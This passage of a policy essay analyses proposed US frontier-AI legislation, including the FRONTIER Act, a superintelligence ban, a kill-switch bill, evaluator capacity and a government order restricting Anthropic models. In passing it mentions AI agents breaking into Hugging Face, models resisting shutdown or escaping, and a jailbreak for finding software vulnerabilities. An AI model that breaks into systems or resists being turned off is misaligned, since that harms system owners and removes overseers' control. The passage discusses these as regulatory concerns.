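Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House floor vote in December. At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

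Some members want to go much further than the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these proposals:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
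- Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a working way to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
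- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a process, led by NIST, to test and verify models.

The ban depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when someone tries to turn it off. The ban might already apply if meeting one criterion is enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet all of them, its developer could argue for years that it fell short.

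Other bills would make developers or operators liable when AI agents hack someone. Liability doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous, but it works badly for the worst risks because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, now proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. He had earlier written the vetoed SB 1047, so he already wanted binding rules when he settled for disclosure in SB 53.

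### The case for stopping at disclosure

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the approach of California, New York and Illinois. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic said much the same in 2025. But the argument is weak against duties to report a model's escape or give evaluators access, because neither depends on which test is currently best.

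CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and counts pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Many legislators are therefore still working on the first step, requiring developers to publish a framework. Copying California's law would now add little, because the large companies it would cover already publish frameworks. To get new information, a state could ask for something those companies don't yet disclose.

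The Trump administration has argued that even the existing state laws can go too far. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), it defended the president's December 2025 order against those laws by saying that a patchwork of rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China. The frontier laws, however, hardly differ from one another. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This shows public support for more regulation, but not which rules would work.

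Some opponents of a weak federal law want more regulation. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the June draft because it would stop states from acting. Anthropic's test for preemption also favors stronger regulation, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced probably isn't strong enough to meet it, since the bill has a higher computation threshold and no whistleblower protection.

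### Would binding rules protect the largest companies?

Rules with fixed costs favour big companies. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. OpenAI made this argument against state rules in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. A year later, OpenAI asked for stricter rules after spending heavily on its own safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

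A company that has paid for safeguards benefits from a rule requiring its rivals to pay for them too. That benefit doesn't make the rule unfair, because without the rule a rival could skip the work and release models sooner.

The thresholds address much of the objection. The Next Web expects Anthropic's thresholds to cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, none of which is a small start-up. The burden would fall hardest on a company that had just crossed the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers would make that change more gradual.

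Large companies could gain an advantage in less obvious ways. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the biggest companies largely decide what those are. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method might have to imitate its competitors. Defining minimum standards by outcome, such as which attackers a security system must stop, would reduce this problem.

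Powers to block releases could also burden developers that publish their weights more than those that don't. An agency can order a company to restrict a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator would therefore have reason to intervene earlier against open-weight models, which are an important source of competition for the largest firms.

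### Are there enough evaluators?

Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. For the risk reports alone, the workload looks manageable. Five developers would produce ten reports a year, and if each review took the 20 business days that the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations:

5 × 2 × 20 = 200 business days

One team could just about do this in a year of roughly 250 business days. But it would need experts in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and automated research, and it would have little time to examine new models between reports.

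Strict independence makes the shortage worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Excluding them all would leave few experts, but accepting them all would make the evaluations less credible. Anthropic suggests shared industry funding, government grants and waiting periods for people who leave a developer. Agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop developers from choosing the most lenient.

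The FRONTIER Act would instead make lenience risky for the verifier, which could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, expects a competitive market of verifiers to follow. The threat of losing a licence should help with faults that someone eventually discovers, but it does less to prevent rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could approve risky models for years before anything went wrong.

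A shortage of qualified evaluators could also lead to an unintended ban on releases. Under Anthropic's second ground, an agency could stop a developer's further releases if its evaluator wasn't qualified enough, even if the developer had hired the best one available. Legislators could avoid this by starting with published reviews and adding the power to block releases once the government had licensed enough evaluators or built its own evaluation team. The June draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, which might have paid for part of such a team.

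### Could the government abuse a power to block?

In the same month as Anthropic's proposal, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The company disabled both models for every customer, according to LatestLY's *Why US Blocked Access to Anthropic Fable 5 and Anthropic Mythos 5* (2026).

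The order cited national security. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a narrow jailbreak that let users find software vulnerabilities. The company replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard consistently could halt new releases by every frontier developer. Montti (2026) also reported in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* that the company disputed the security concerns. Outsiders know the government's reasoning mainly from Anthropic, so they can't easily tell whether the order was justified.

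The case supports the fear of arbitrary power, but it is a poor argument for keeping current law, because the government acted without any of the proposed powers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles". Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to put the basis for an emergency order in writing and justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one. The order would expire, and Congress would receive a copy. Anthropic's proposed equal-treatment rule would add a useful check. Under it, officials would have had to explain why they restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

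The power to block models could also be misused politically. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require audits of some AI systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. An agency that could block models over such findings could pressure companies over their models' answers. Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act reduce this risk by tying the blocking power to catastrophic harm.

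Neither fully closes the route the government used in June. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still use export controls and say they were acting on other grounds. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the same written reasons, deadlines and court review whenever the government takes a frontier model off the market, whichever law it uses.
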